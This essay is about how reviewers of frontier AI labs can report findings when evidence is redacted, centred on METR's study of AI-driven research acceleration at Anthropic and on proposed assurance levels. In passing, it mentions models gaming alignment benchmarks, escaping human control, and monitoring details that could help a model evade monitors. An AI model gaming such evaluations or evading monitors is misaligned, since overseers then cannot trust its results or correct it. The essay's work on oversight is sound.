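The last step can reveal a slant even when every published sentence is true. Suppose the confidential report contains 20 pieces of evidence about M. Ten suggest that it is speeding up research, and ten suggest that it isn't. The lab removes eight pieces, seven of them from the first group. If the lab had chosen the eight at random, the chance of removing at least seven from that group would be about 1%.

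That wouldn't prove bad faith, because evidence that M speeds up research may also reveal how, which gives the lab a fair reason to withhold it. But whatever the motive, the public version would make M look less useful than it is. The reviewer can correct this with one sentence: "Most of the evidence the lab withheld suggests that M helps more than the published evidence implies."

### METR's study of research at Anthropic

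The most important public verdict on secret evidence so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

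METR's access was good but limited. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected and never asked to try the unreleased models, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided.

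Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. The team wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

Part of the case was that Anthropic's capability index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa explains that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how difficulty is spread among the benchmark tasks gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the versions tested fit the data about equally well.

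METR could not fully explain why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. Outsiders could not have discovered this themselves, so it shows what full access can add to a public debate.

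METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. If the contributions add together and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. With a 1.3-fold speed-up and the same share for AI, it would be moving at about 1.06 times its old rate without that help.

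The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the evidence from staff doesn't settle whether it is right. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but were trying far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still wait weeks for the results.

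METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR also disclosed two possible conflicts of interest, so readers can take them into account. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

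AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That's a fair headline, but it omits the word "likely", the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3.

### What METR could not show

METR wrote in its redaction statement that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence for them. A table lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and the text covers the other important redactions where they occur. METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Its companion review of Anthropic's August report also describes every redaction that mattered to the review's conclusions.

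The accounts by Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz suggest that the gaps fall roughly like this:

| Subject | What readers can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace has about doubled | The benchmark trend, its ranges and the results of other methods | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI is responsible for most of the acceleration | METR's estimate, staff comments and poll results | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
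| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | The conclusion | The details of the bottlenecks |
| Future models | No specific forecasts | Anthropic's forecasts of their performance |

A skeptical reader can use the published ranges to dispute the first finding but has to take the third almost entirely on trust. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, since METR called the hidden evidence the most informative. However, METR also wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it, so seeing it might not settle the question.

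According to METR, Anthropic made the redactions to avoid speeding up its competitors' work. White (2026), the company's UK head, wrote in December that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence and METR's verdict could bring it tighter regulation. But a company may also want investors to hear that it is moving fast, so its agreement is weaker support than a second independent opinion.

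### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra had argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. A financial auditor can check a company's profits because accountants broadly agree on how to measure them, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those benchmarks. Most of the companies' claims about such risks are too vague to prove or disprove.

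Cotra concludes that the world needs more concrete evidence before it needs certificates, and that evaluators should publish as much of that evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators to report honestly what they saw, but not to judge difficult scientific questions for them.

Cotra expects two benefits besides exposing weak evaluators. First, companies would learn more from one another's safety work. Sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so they now rely mainly on public documents, which seldom contain enough detail to copy. Second, scientists outside the industry could join the argument about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from moving quickly than a company's employees do.

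Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them, but a reader of the acceleration study can't.

METR's account of the redacted evidence strengthens Cotra's argument. Readers lose little by taking a reviewer's word for a clear test result. But when people who have seen all the evidence still disagree about what it means, the verdict depends on how they weighed it, which outsiders cannot check. The split within METR's team suggests this was such a case.

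### What secrecy protects

Anthropic argues that publishing some of its safety information would help malicious people or competitors, so it instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also think transparency alone is not enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and even published ones may need an expert to interpret them.

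Secrecy also gives reviewers more access. METR might have received much less from Anthropic if it had insisted on publishing whatever it saw. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all.

The two sides disagree most sharply about competitors learning from the evidence, which Cotra wants and Anthropic fears. Both can be right about different kinds of evidence. If Lab L publishes how its monitors catch sabotage, other labs can install better monitors, although Lab L should withhold details that would help a model evade monitoring. If it publishes which changes to training produced the largest gains, other labs can copy them and everyone speeds up. Cotra's argument is therefore strong for evidence about safeguards but much weaker for evidence that shows how to speed up research.

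Measurements are harder to classify. A competitor can't work out how to get a speed-up from its size alone, but could learn where to look from a detailed breakdown. The lab should have to explain why each such figure is sensitive, because a general reference to "commercial sensitivity" covers nearly everything a company knows. The reviewer should publish whether it found the explanation convincing.

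### Four compromises

Adding a second reviewer with full access would test the first one's judgment without revealing anything more to competitors. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving Lab L's forecast. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both wrongly approve it is 4%. But if each reviewer's 20% includes a 10% chance that the lab's data would mislead anyone, and their other mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 11%. The second reviewer should therefore choose different records, interview different people and write down a conclusion before reading the first one's.

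The lab could also release the evidence later. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the evidence then would let scientists judge whether the reviewer had read it well. That would be too late for anyone deciding whether M is safe to use now, but it would still discourage careless reviews if the lab committed to a release date when it made the redaction. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, similarly requires US officials to set a date or event for declassification when they first classify something. Its usual default of ten years would be far too long for AI.

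Ranges can replace exact figures where the whole range leads to the same conclusion. If staff at Lab L use M for 8% of their working hours, "under 15%" is precise enough for the public. A range is much less helpful when it includes a threshold. A lab that reported a speed-up of "between 1.5 and 2.5" would hide whether its pace had doubled, which is what readers most want to know. Ranges also don't help with evidence that isn't numerical, such as an engineer's explanation of why the next model may be harder to build.

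The fourth option is to show the evidence to a government in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Byrne (2026) asked for METR's full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Unlike most reviewers, a government can act on what it reads. But its officials may lack the expertise to interpret the evidence, and the public has to trust both them and METR. The officials should at least publish whether they agree with the reviewer.

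Delayed release is the only one of the four options that eventually lets any scientist check the work, but only the second reviewer and the government can help while the decision is still open. Lab L could reasonably use a second reviewer now and publish most of the evidence after a year.

### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a quick way to tell a thorough review from a light one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the AI auditing institute AVERI and others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives the paper's estimates from that time.

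| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, and some internal information about it | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, computing records and safety documents, and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
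| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any system or decision | Sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Very little, since the aim is to rule out any significant deception | Perhaps late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of the contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if companies followed this advice. The AAL definitions are still useful to someone who doubts the recommendation.

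The first two levels differ mainly in how much the auditors rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-1, they mostly take its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they use direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, and should be able to notice if the company reports only favorable results.

A short calculation shows why the level belongs in the verdict. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Lab L's report contains a serious flaw, and a light review would catch 30% of such flaws. If that review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

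(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

If a deeper review would catch 70% of serious flaws and finds none, the chance that the assessment has one falls to about 7%. The detection rates here are invented. The deeper and shallower reviewers could both truthfully publish the same sentence: "We found no serious flaws."

METR's acceleration study doesn't fully match either of the first two levels. Its length, interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2. But METR could not complete the check on computing power, and it did not try out the unreleased models, although an AAL-1 audit would normally include trying out the model under review. It also studied the pace of research, while Brundage and colleagues had safety and security audits in mind. A single label would hide these differences, so a reviewer should give a level for each main finding, or at least explain where the access fell short of the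 label.

### A sample verdict on Lab L

Here is what three reviewers might publish about the forecast after six weeks at the lab:

> Between October 5 and November 13, the three of us reviewed Lab L's forecast that model M is "very unlikely" (5–20%) to double the lab's rate of progress within six months. We read the full report, checked 59 of 300 records and interviewed ten staff. The lab refused to show us one team's usage logs. Two of us put the chance at 20–35%, and the third agrees with the lab. Our doubts rest mainly on survey answers that the lab redacted. We assume the lab gave us a complete list of its tests. This limited-assurance verdict expires when the lab upgrades M. The lab could not block publication.

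A competitor learns almost nothing from this about how M works, but a regulator can see which logs to request and which redaction to challenge, and a journalist can ask the lab why it refused. Reporting the disagreement is also more informative than reporting an average of "about 20%", which would suggest that the reviewers roughly agreed with the lab when two of the three did not.

The lab will probably want to soften the third sentence, perhaps to "we had access to usage logs from nine teams". That would be true, but readers would not learn that there was a tenth team, or that the lab had refused a request. The reviewers should keep the original.

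Reviewers should also write their own one-line summary, since many people will read only that: "Two of three reviewers think Lab L has underestimated the chance that its AI will double its rate of progress, but the lab withheld some of the evidence." If they leave this to the lab's press office, it may announce only that independent experts have reviewed the forecast.
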